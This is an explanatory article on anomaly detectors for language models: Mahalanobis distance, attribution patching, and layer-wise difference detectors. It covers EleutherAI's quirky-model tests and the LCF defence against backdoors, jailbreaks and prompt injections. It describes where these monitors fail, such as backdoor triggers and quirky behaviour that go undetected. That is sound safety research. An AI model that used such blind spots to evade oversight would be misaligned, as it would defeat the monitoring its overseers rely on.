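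where m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and α is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. As *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains, S is right on average but unstable, while the identity matrix is stable but may be badly wrong. The mixture trades one kind of error against the other, and it always has an inverse. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), shrinkage worked better than the ordinary estimate at spotting unfamiliar user requests with only five or ten training examples per class.

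Shrinkage can make deviations in low-variance directions harder to detect when the true variances differ a lot. In the first example, where the variances were 100 and 1 and their average was 50.5, shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes them to 95.05 and 5.95. The point (10, 0) still has D ≈ 1, but D for the point (0, 5) falls from 5 to about 2. *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) notes that this kind of shrinkage brings only marginal gains when the variances are widely dispersed or examples are plentiful. Ledoit and Wolf developed a more flexible version in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) that can do considerably better. Shrinkage also can't fully stop the division by variance from playing down signals in high-variance directions, a weakness that *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) analyses.

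### A perfect score from normal data alone

A small trusted set can also produce a perfect AUROC that means nothing. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove that if n is no greater than d + 1, every example used in the fitting has exactly the same distance from the centre:

D² = (n − 1)²/n.

This holds for any data without exact redundancies, such as duplicate examples, as long as the computation uses only the directions that the examples span. No fitted point can therefore look like an outlier, however strange it is. With three points in a plane, for instance, rescaling turns any triangle into an equilateral one, so each corner has D² = 4/3.

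Suppose a researcher fits the distance to 200 trusted examples with 4,096 dimensions, adding 0.01 to every variance to make Σ invertible, and then uses the same 200 examples as the normal class in the test. All of them have D² ≈ 198. If the true variances are all 1, a new example from the same normal population has D² of about 390,000, because most of its deviation lies in directions where the fitted examples had no variance, and the formula divides the squared deviation in those directions by 0.01. The test gives an AUROC of 1.000 for malicious prompts, but it would give the same result for new normal prompts.

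If the researcher ignores the unspanned directions instead of adding a constant, a fresh example has a D² of only about 10, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0, even though this technical choice has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

The gap in D² between fitted examples and new normal ones shrinks slowly as the trusted set grows. Even with 50,000 Gaussian examples, D² averages 4,096 for the fitted examples and about 4,460 for new normal ones. D² therefore separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.997, although both come from the same population.

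Pires and Branco also show that the same geometry can easily make other methods flag too many normal observations. They simulated groups of 40 Gaussian observations with 2,000 variables and ran five outlier detectors, each set to flag 2.5% of normal observations, or one in 40. Two of the detectors flagged medians of 12 and 17 observations per group. With five variables, the detector that had flagged 12 flagged a median of 2.

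The solution is to score only normal examples that were not used for fitting, as Johnston and colleagues did. If data are scarce, the builder can leave out one example at a time, refit on the rest and score the one left out. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* does this with 200 clean examples to set its alarm threshold when combining layers. As a quick check, the builder can compute the AUROC between the fitted examples and fresh trusted ones, where a value far from 0.5 is a warning.

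### Close relatives

Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues proposed, is meant to remove the contribution of uninformative directions. It takes the distance to the nearest class mean and subtracts the distance to the centre of all the data pooled together. A direction that doesn't distinguish the classes adds about the same amount to both distances, so it cancels out. In a simulation where only one direction was informative, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00. When the task was to detect requests outside the categories an assistant handles, using BERT, an early language model from Google, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers trained BERT on the labelled categories, the standard and relative distances both scored about 0.98. The method needs more than one class, because if the trusted set is a single group, the two distances are identical and the difference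 is always zero.

Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the Gaussian assumption. They store the trusted activations and measure a new one's distance from the closest of them, or from the k-th closest. A point midway between the code cluster and the poetry cluster would get a high score. This flexibility doesn't always help. In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, nearest neighbours missed 40.1% of unfamiliar images on average, against 37.2% for plain Mahalanobis distance, and did better on only three of the 12 models.

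The local outlier factor adjusts for some regions being more crowded than others. It estimates the density of trusted points around the new activation from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, does the same for each of those neighbours, and divides the neighbours' average density by the new point's density. A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means it is isolated. A point 5 units from a tight cluster can therefore be suspicious even if the same distance from a loose cluster would be normal. In practice, the method may differ little from Mahalanobis distance. The two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across the datasets and layers that Johnston and colleagues tested.

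### Use on language models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an influential early use of Mahalanobis distance on a large language model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to reject strange or harmful requests without listing every kind of harm. They fitted the distance to activations from ordinary requests for help and tested it on requests meant to elicit harmful answers.

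Their trusted set had no natural classes, so they created a "simplified" relative distance, which is the full D² minus the D² computed from the diagonal alone. The subtraction lowers the score when individual numbers are extreme but leaves it high when their combination is unusual. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18, while (1, 1) scores about −1.

Larger models gave better detection, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC over all models and layers was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Choosing the best result somewhat overstates how well the method works. With ten harmful examples to learn from, the AUROC rose to 0.94. Ten examples also brought a model with 13 million parameters to 0.86, slightly above what the 4,000 times larger model reached without them. Bai and colleagues note that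 their score measures departure from the helpfulness data, and that harmful requests are only one kind of departure.

Johnston and colleagues tried a version of the simplified distance in preliminary experiments but dropped it after it did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance. They report that an earlier study of quirky models reached the same conclusion.

The broader idea is still in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance to the second-to-last layer of a safety filter. It computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags inputs that are far from both. *Trust The Typical* (2026) models safe prompts and treats departures from them as potentially harmful. Its harmful group includes off-topic queries as well as toxic and adversarial ones.

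The plain distance is a strong baseline for detecting unfamiliar text. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared it with the paper's own, much more elaborate detector, a separate neural network of about 8 million parameters trained on the activations. The task was again to spot requests outside an assistant's categories. On three sizes of the open model Qwen3, from smallest to largest, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.856, 0.867 and 0.903, and the elaborate detector scored 0.856, 0.861 and 0.900. On a second test, with text from other sources as the anomalies, Mahalanobis distance led 0.939 to 0.764 on the smallest model but only 0.951 to 0.949 on the largest. Both tests involve a change of subject or source, a broad difference that the distance should be good at detecting.

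## What happened when the give-away names were removed from the quirky-model tests?

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced EleutherAI's quirky models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models (trained them further on a narrow task) separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which gave 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob".

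In the addition task, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. Given 23 + 45 = 78, the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. Bob judges whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Paris and wrong about New York. In natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob looks for words such as "not" or "never". He judges the sentiment of a review by checking it against a list of 2,000 positive words. A Bob prompt counts as anomalous even when his rule gives the right answer.

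Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only on Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, since an overseer may be unable to check answers to hard ones. They then tested whether it could separate Bob prompts from Alice prompts in the hardest quarter. This design is sensible because a detector that merely reacts to hard questions would give both groups high scores and fail to separate them.

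The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers. The detector then computed the Mahalanobis distance on the probes' outputs, one number per layer, instead of on raw activations. Its average AUROC was about 0.94, and it was close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule.

The name "Bob" appeared in every anomalous prompt and in no normal one, so a detector could have separated them by the name alone. Ordinary logistic-regression probes scored lowest, between 0.78 and 0.85, on the three tasks where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, even though those prompts contained the names too. This suggests that the probes weren't detecting only the names, but it isn't decisive, because a model that doesn't use a name may not keep information about it through many of its layers.

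### Thirty-two names instead of two

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector and it could not separate the groups by newness alone.

EleutherAI's team ran the same detector, Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the open model Mistral 7B, on both versions of the test. Its score was the same or lower with the extra names on every task except modular addition, and in many cases it was much lower. The original detector, which used probe outputs, also did significantly worse. The team had thought it might be fairly unaffected, because the output of a good probe for the right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

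Scores dropped substantially on sentiment and NLI but barely changed on hemisphere. With logistic-regression probes, the 2023 detector averaged 0.999 on sentiment, 0.993 on NLI and 0.997 on hemisphere across the eight models. With the new names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.687, 0.568 and 0.988. These figures come from different detectors and sets of models, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of the names.

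The new names removed the crudest shortcut, but a subtler one remains. The models saw all 32 names during fine-tuning and had to learn which ones called for the faulty rule, so a detector can succeed by picking up how the model sorts names into two kinds. That is closer to the mechanism of interest than detecting the word "Bob", but recognising a Bob-like name is not the same as using Bob's rule. The two lists of names might also differ in a cruder way. If one contained mostly men's names and the other mostly women's, a model could tell them apart without fine-tuning. Johnston and colleagues did not check how well the text alone would separate the groups.

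### The methods they compared

Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were the simple methods. Several others were more ambitious, and attribution patching came closest to Christiano's idea of examining the reasons behind an answer.

Each layer's attention consists of parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in these models. To find out how much a head contributes to an answer, a researcher can replace its output with its average output and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every head would take over 1,000 extra runs per prompt. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from one forward run and one backward run that computes slopes:

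ΔS ≈ (ō − o) · ∂S/∂o.

S is the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", o is the head's output on this prompt, and ō is its average output. If the output lies 2 units above average in a direction where each unit raises S by 0.3, replacing it with the average changes S by about −0.6. The formula assumes that S changes linearly with the head's output, so the estimate can be poor for large changes.

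The detector then applies Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to each layer's list of 32 effects. A prompt counts as anomalous if the heads contribute to the answer in an unusual pattern. Johnston and colleagues also tried a variant called probe shift, which trains a probe at a middle layer to predict the model's answer, then compares a replacement's effect on the probe's output with its effect on the model's answer.

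Two other methods transform the activations before scoring them. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The researchers either counted the features that fired on a test prompt but never on a trusted one, or used a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features. The second method uses a normalising flow, a reversible function trained to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. They scored its output by probability under the simple distribution or by Mahalanobis distance. They had trained both tools on the original Llama 3.1 8B, before any quirky fine-tuning, and for only two of its layers.

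Quantum entropy is an offline method that rescales the activations so that the trusted data have equal variance in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. Its score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that direction.

To see why this helps, suppose half the batch is anomalous and lies 5 standard deviations away in a single direction. The batch's variance is then 1 + 5²/4 = 7.25 in that direction and 1 in every other. If the batch is large enough to estimate that direction accurately, distance along it separates the normal and anomalous examples with an AUROC above 0.999. In the earlier example, the full Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.58 on the same shift.

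### Perfect on arithmetic, much worse elsewhere

The table lists AUROCs for scores combined across layers. The attribution columns use the local outlier factor. The Mistral figures are from EleutherAI's first progress report, and the Llama figures are from Johnston and colleagues.

| Task | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, attribution | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, attribution |
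|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
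| City population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.479 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.925 | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.541 | 0.789 | 0.659 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.849 | 0.741 | 0.791 | 0.730 |

On addition with Llama, the local outlier factor and both autoencoder scores also reached 1.000, and the flow with Mahalanobis distance reached 0.999, so arithmetic doesn't help rank these methods. Some other methods did poorly on it, though. Scoring by the flow's own probabilities gave 0.489, and on Mistral, a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, modelled on an earlier probe for "sleeper agent" models, scored 0.408.

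On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five, so its overall average of 0.741 doesn't describe any of the tasks well. The Llama results are a fairer test of the methods than the Mistral results, because EleutherAI held Llama back until it had finished trying out methods on Mistral.

None of the more complex online methods clearly beat the simple ones. On Llama, the autoencoder's count of new features and the flow with Mahalanobis distance both averaged 0.737. EleutherAI was somewhat surprised that the flow matched plain Mahalanobis distance so closely on each dataset, since a flow should change the activations' distribution considerably. The local outlier factor came first among the online methods, at 0.762, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance comes entirely from SciQ. On the other nine tasks, both average 0.783.

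Mistral's averages also need care, because the attribution average includes squaring, a task with no activation scores. On the nine shared tasks, attribution averages 0.836, behind the local outlier factor at 0.846 and Mahalanobis distance at 0.871. Quantum entropy averages 0.936, a clear improvement that comes almost entirely from NLI and sentiment, where Mahalanobis distance had room to improve. However, quantum entropy is an offline method, so it had the advantage of using the test batch.

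### Figures that do not match

EleutherAI's progress report gives an average of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, while Johnston and colleagues give 0.816. The 0.871 is the plain average of the nine combined scores in the table. Johnston and colleagues leave the combined scores blank for this detector and list results from layer 25 instead, but those average 0.836, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. Some of the underlying results also changed. For example, the average over single layers on the population task went from 0.635 in the progress report to 0.867 in the paper. Without an explanation for these changes, the gap between 0.871 and 0.816 is a reasonable measure of how uncertain the figure is.

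Johnston and colleagues are also inconsistent about which models learned to misbehave. Their methods section lists failures on modular addition and authors (who wrote a given book) for Mistral, and on SciQ, hemisphere and authors for Llama. Their results section lists Llama's failures as NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. The discrepancy over NLI may come from two ways of measuring quirkiness. Both use how much better an Alice prompt predicts Alice's answers than Bob's, and how much better a Bob prompt predicts Bob's answers than Alice's. The paper averages the two differences, while EleutherAI's second progress report takes the smaller one. A model with differences of 2 and −0.5 would pass on the average (0.75) but fail on the minimum.

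The researchers write that they excluded the combinations where the model had not learned the quirk, but the published averages can only be reproduced by including most of them. Including them matters because a model that answers the same way for both names has no misbehaviour to detect. Llama's Mahalanobis average rises from 0.741 to 0.816 without SciQ and hemisphere, and to 0.857 without NLI as well. Much of that rise comes from arithmetic making up a larger share of what remains.

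Another defect of SciQ is that over 99% of the correct answers to its easy questions are "true", while over 99% of those to its hard questions are "false". A detector fitted on the easy questions has very few examples of the model preparing to answer "false", so it may treat that as anomalous. On hard questions where Alice and Bob disagree, Alice nearly always gives the unfamiliar answer, "false", and Bob answers "true".

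The Mistral results fit this explanation. Mahalanobis distance restricted to the main principal components scored 0.496, about chance, on SciQ questions where the two agree. Where they disagree, it scored 0.195, so it usually ranked the correct, normal prompts as more anomalous. The detector seems to have responded to which answer the model would give rather than how the model arrived at it.

### Do the detectors draw the same distinctions?

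The 0.97 correlation mentioned earlier between Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor comes from Mistral, and the 0.99 correlation between Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder's count of new features comes from Llama. With attribution patching on Mistral, the correlation is only 0.60.

These figures show that the activation-based methods succeed and fail on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same prompts. The wide gap in scores between arithmetic and the other tasks also inflates the figures. The combined scores for Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder count correlate at 0.99 over all ten Llama tasks, but at about 0.5 over the five non-arithmetic tasks. Five scores near chance are too few to establish much, but the 0.99 is weaker evidence that the methods are equivalent than it appears to be.

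Another check is whether detection depends on Bob's answers differing from Alice's. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.828 on questions where they agree and 0.790 where they disagree. On Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. A detector of wrong answers would do better where they disagree. A detector of Bob's rule could do equally well on both sets, since the model may follow the rule even when it leads to the right answer, but a detector of Bob-like names could too.

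### Misbehaviour without alarms, and alarms without misbehaviour

Two cases in which detection and behaviour came apart are more informative than the averages.

Llama learned to follow Bob's rule on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors' average AUROC was only 0.494 on population and 0.528 on sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods would not reliably detect.

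The population task is a weak example because it has the same defect as SciQ. It asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and the difficulty measure counts bigger cities as easier, so the easy questions all have the answer "yes" and the hard ones "no". This imbalance can't fully explain the detectors' failures, because Mahalanobis distance still scored 1.000 for Mistral on this task. Sentiment is a clearer example of failure. Quantum entropy still reached 0.789 on it, so the activations contained some usable signal that most of the online detectors missed.

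Plots of Mistral's activations suggest what went wrong on the sentiment task. At layer 16, positive answers separated clearly from negative ones, and questions on which Alice and Bob agree separated less cleanly from those on which they disagree, but Alice prompts did not separate from Bob prompts. On the population task, the direction of greatest variation at that layer did separate Alice prompts from Bob prompts.

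The opposite mismatch occurred with Mistral on modular addition. This is one of the tasks where the model supposedly failed to learn the quirk, yet Mahalanobis distance and quantum entropy both scored 1.000. If the model answers in nearly the same way for both kinds of name, the perfect scores must come from something other than a difference in behaviour, most likely the names themselves.

The published results can't rule out that the detector found a real difference in mechanism that never reached the output. Mistral might have started a different computation for Bob than for Alice and failed to complete either one. Hard modular sums were difficult for these models, and in the 2023 study a probe trained on the correct answers, using Alice prompts, reached only 0.60 on them. Even if the detector was right, an overseer who received these alarms would be investigating a model that was not visibly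 misbehaving.

Across tasks, quirkiness correlated much more strongly with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for Llama (0.745) than for Mistral (0.150).

### What predicted success

The distance between the two groups of activations was a better predictor. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues computed

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ(Alice) and μ(Bob) are the average activations on the two kinds of test prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. As noted earlier, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception at the upper end. An earlier version of the analysis also had three exceptions in the other direction, all of them single layers of Mistral with fairly good detection despite low separation.

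The thresholds are surprisingly low. If the groups are equally large, the difference between their averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance, which is 0.25% when S is 0.01 and 2.5% when S is 0.1. Detection can therefore work when more than 97% of the variation in the activations is unrelated to that difference.

S measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of prompt, whatever the reason. This separation makes detection possible, but it is only weakly related to how differently the model answers. EleutherAI computed the same ratio for the models' output scores, and its relationship with S had an R² of 0.09. S also can't help someone decide whether to trust a detector in deployment, because computing it requires labelled examples of misbehaviour.

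Llama had lower separation than Mistral, and was also less confident and less often confidently wrong on the non-arithmetic tasks. Johnston and colleagues wonder whether more training makes anomalies harder to detect, which would run opposite to the trend that Bai and colleagues found with larger models, but two models are too few to tell.

### Where attribution did better, and why the team stopped

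Attribution patching did worse on average, but it sometimes worked when Mahalanobis distance on activations barely did. On NLI with Mistral, it scored 0.925, against 0.568 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.814 for quantum entropy. It also did better when Alice and Bob disagreed (0.989) than when they agreed (0.930), as one would hope from a method based on what drives the answer. On sentiment with Llama, probe shift scored 0.741, against 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. Probe shift was also less sensitive to the choice of layer.

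For some combinations of model, task and layer, activation-based detectors performed at chance while attribution-based detectors did modestly better. The reverse was much less common.

This suggests that the two kinds of method could complement each other, but simple combinations did not help. Averaging their Mahalanobis scores gave 0.843 on Mistral, and joining the two lists of numbers before computing the distance gave 0.850. On NLI, joining the lists gave only 0.468, while attribution alone scored 0.908 with the same distance. One likely reason is that 32 attribution effects per layer have little effect on a distance that also includes 4,096 activations.

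The detectors may also have covered the wrong components. In a separate experiment, the team swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts. A connection between the MLPs in two late layers appeared to play a large part in switching behaviour on several tasks, and detectors that patch only attention heads could not have found it. The swapping method can't serve as an anomaly detector itself because it requires known examples of misbehaviour.

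In *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a summary of the first round of experiments, the team acknowledged that none of its attribution methods consistently beat baselines that look only at activations. After the Llama results, EleutherAI put the work aside and said it might return to it if it came up with a "compelling and significantly novel approach". Johnston and colleagues still think such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low. They warn that performance could fall to chance on real tasks, and that testing this would require benchmarks much closer to the intended use.

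## Do differences between layers tell more than the layers themselves?

Most of the detectors in the quirky-model tests scored each layer's activation separately. Another group of detectors uses the change from one layer to the next. The layer-wise difference is

δ(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1),

the activation at one layer minus the activation at the layer before. This is exactly what layer ℓ adds to the residual stream.

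The intuition is that a model processes ordinary input in small, regular steps. If a trigger or a malicious instruction changes how the model processes the input, some layer has to add something unusual, which appears as an unusually large difference between that layer's activations and the previous layer's.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) gives a second argument. Large components that persist from layer to layer, such as the identity of the current word, often dominate raw activations. Subtracting one layer's activations from the next layer's should remove this background and leave what the model is doing at that point. This would help with confounds such as names and topics, which also persist across layers. But subtraction removes only what stays the same. What a layer adds also depends on the words in the prompt, because the layer computes it from the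 current activations, so a detector that uses differences can still respond to a confound.

### What subtraction can add

Anyone who has h(ℓ−1) and h(ℓ) can calculate δ(ℓ), and anyone who has h(ℓ−1) and δ(ℓ) can recover h(ℓ) by adding them. The two pairs therefore contain the same information. Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix also gives them the same score. Let x be the first pair, written as one long vector with mean μ and covariance Σ. The second pair is Ax, where A is the matrix that does the subtraction. Its mean is Aμ and its covariance is AΣAᵀ, so

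D²(Ax) = (x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = D²(x).

This holds for covariances estimated from data as well, provided that there are enough examples to invert them. The same is true of a linear probe, because

u·h(ℓ−1) + v·h(ℓ) = (u + v)·h(ℓ−1) + v·δ(ℓ).

Any score that a linear probe can produce from one pair, it can also produce from the other.

The equality no longer holds if the builder keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Suppose a value a at one layer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The next layer adds an independent amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving a value b with a variance of 101. One new prompt has a = 0 and b = 5, which is a jump between layers. Another has a = 30 and b = 30, which is a steady offset with no jump.

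| Distance D | Jump (0, 5) | Steady offset (30, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance, a and b | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Full covariance, a and b − a | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Diagonal only, a and b | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Diagonal only, a and b − a | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| b − a alone | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The diagonal distance on a and b almost misses the jump, because 5 is small for a number that usually varies by 10. It also counts the steady offset twice. Switching to the difference fixes both problems, but only by measuring the jump on a different scale, which the full covariance already used. The last row shows that a detector using only differences can't detect a steady offset.

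The change of scale helps only if neighbouring layers are correlated strongly enough. If a number has standard deviation σ at both layers and its two values have correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, a jump stands out 2.2 times as much in the difference as in the raw value, and with ρ = 0.99 about 7 times as much. With ρ below 0.5, subtraction makes the jump harder to see. The residual stream carries most of its content forward, so high correlations are plausible for most layers.

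A gain from scaling can still be useful. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the full covariance of two neighbouring layers has about 67 million entries, and inverting it requires at least 8,193 trusted examples. A diagonal distance on the difference requires estimating only 4,096 averages and 4,096 variances, so it can use the correlation between layers when trusted data are scarce, though it still ignores correlations between different numbers within a layer. Shrinkage also changes the scaling, so the equality doesn't hold with it either.

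### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Min, Pham and Sun build Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), an unsupervised detector that uses differences between layers.

1. Run 200 clean prompts through the model and record the last token's activation at every layer, before the model writes anything.
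2. Calculate the differences between neighbouring layers. For each of the 4,096 or so numbers in each difference, compute the average and standard deviation over the 200 prompts.
3. Score each layer by the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of its difference from the average difference.
4. Convert each layer's score to a z-score. If a layer's clean scores average 64 with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 79 becomes 3.
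5. Combine the 28 to 48 z-scores with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time with a full covariance matrix and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
6. Set the threshold so that 10% of the clean prompts' leave-one-out scores exceed it.

If a new prompt exceeds the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message instead of the model's answer. The extra computation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Despite the intuition behind it, LCF measures how unusual a jump is rather than how large it is. A layer that normally adds a lot also gets a high score in step 3 if it adds almost nothing on one prompt. The second distance rises when the layers' scores are either unusually low or unusually high.

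Min, Pham and Sun tested LCF on 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four base models, two kinds of bad behaviour (an insult or a refusal) and seven kinds of trigger. The triggers included an odd word, a fixed opening phrase and a rewrite in archaic English. The researchers also tested LCF on jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process), using the unmodified base models.

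| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Clean prompts flagged in the backdoor tests | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks flagged | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests flagged | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts flagged in the jailbreak tests | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
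| Injected text instructions flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected code flagged in programming questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

Without a defence, nearly all the backdoor attacks succeeded. Min, Pham and Sun's headline figures for the first row are lower for two models, 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for the larger Qwen, because they exclude one combination for each. In both excluded cases, the trigger was picked at random from several, and about 77% of attacks got past LCF. Their reason in both cases is that the model behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts. That is a fair reason to call the test broken, but someone deploying LCF wouldn't know in advance which models to exclude.

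The false-positive rates of 12% to 16% exceed the 10% target. Min, Pham and Sun attribute this to chance variation with only 200 calibration prompts. Chance alone should put some combinations above 10% and others below, yet 53 of the 56 were above, though the combinations may not be independent tests. Another possible reason is that the leave-one-out procedure covers only the second distance. The averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 4 still come from all 200 prompts, so the calibration prompts look slightly more typical than new clean prompts.

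### Did the differences matter?

Min, Pham and Sun compared 16 candidate signals on Llama to justify using differences between layers. Differences separated triggered from clean prompts best, with an average gap of 2.2 standard deviations. The paper names only some of the other signals, including attention entropy, cosine similarity and norms. It doesn't name Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the appendices don't list the 16.

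The comparison leaves out the most relevant baseline, which is the same diagonal distance computed on the layers themselves. The results show that the distance on differences can catch many backdoors with 200 clean prompts, but they don't show that it beats this baseline. A simple test would be to repeat the six steps with h(ℓ) in place of δ(ℓ). If differences did better, a second comparison could show whether a detector that models the correlation between neighbouring layers does as well.

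The ablation the paper does report varies the number of layers. A version of LCF that used only the difference at the third-last layer let through 9.7% of attacks on Llama, 14.2% on the smaller Qwen, 0.1% on Gemma and 8.2% on the larger Qwen. The all-layer version did much better on only one model, did slightly worse on Gemma, and had more false positives on every model. Its main advantage is that nobody has to guess the right layer. On the smaller Qwen, the single-layer version let through 70% of attacks with one kind of trigger, because the signal was in the middle of the network.

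Min, Pham and Sun give preliminary evidence that the best depth also varies with the threat, with jailbreaks standing out in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in later layers. There are exceptions. For example, when the injected text was in a programming question, the signal was strongest in late layers on three of the four models.

### What the controls rule out

A jailbreak combines a harmful request with an unusual framing, and either could trigger a detector. Min, Pham and Sun therefore also tested harmful requests with no special framing. On Llama, LCF flagged 27% of these plain requests, 13% of clean prompts and 92% of "do anything now" jailbreaks, so it probably responded mostly to the jailbreaks' framing. On the larger Qwen, it flagged 92% of the plain requests, so harmful content, or something else that distinguishes those requests from the calibration prompts,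 was enough to trigger it.

The information was available in the smaller models too. LLMScan, a rival detector trained on labelled jailbreaks, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the plain harmful requests for every model, while LCF's ranged from 0.647 on Llama to 0.937 on the larger Qwen. The remaining control is to test LCF on harmless requests in the same jailbreak template. If LCF flagged most of those as well, it would be detecting the template.

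Every injection makes the prompt longer, so the researchers checked whether length affected the results of the injection tests. They compared the change in length with the change in score between each clean prompt and its injected version. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting, ranging from −0.17 to −0.67, so longer injections raised the score less. Adjusting for length made the measured effect 1.5 to 5 times larger.

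This is good evidence against the simplest version of the confound. But every pair in the calculation contains an injection, so the check can't show what would happen if someone added a harmless sentence. In the paper's examples, each injection also comes after a label in capitals that marks it as an instruction to the assistant. If all the injections had such a label, a search for it would also catch 100% of them.

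But the label isn't always enough to trigger LCF. In one programming question on Llama, adding labelled malicious code lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57. LCF caught all the injected code in emails, where code looks out of place, but only 43% of it in programming questions on Llama. One would expect this difference from a detector of unusual material.

LCF also failed to predict when models would choose a false answer to questions based on common misconceptions, with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580. Min, Pham and Sun explain that triggers, jailbreaks and injections all change the input, but a model can get a question wrong even when nothing about it looks odd.

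### The same classifier on levels and on differences

Damirchi and colleagues ran the direct comparison missing for LCF, though on a different task and with labelled data. Their task was to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations each candidate answer produced.

The first test used the size of each jump between layers, without training a classifier. On Llama 3.1 8B, jump size worked better than other simple measures such as acceleration and curvature, but not consistently across datasets. On Qwen2.5 14B, none of the measures came close to the model's own accuracy at choosing answers. Jump size was therefore an unreliable guide, at least to correctness.

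The researchers then trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, on the differences across all layers and tokens. They trained the same kind of network on raw activations for comparison. They used one set of questions for training and nine for testing, including the one used for training.

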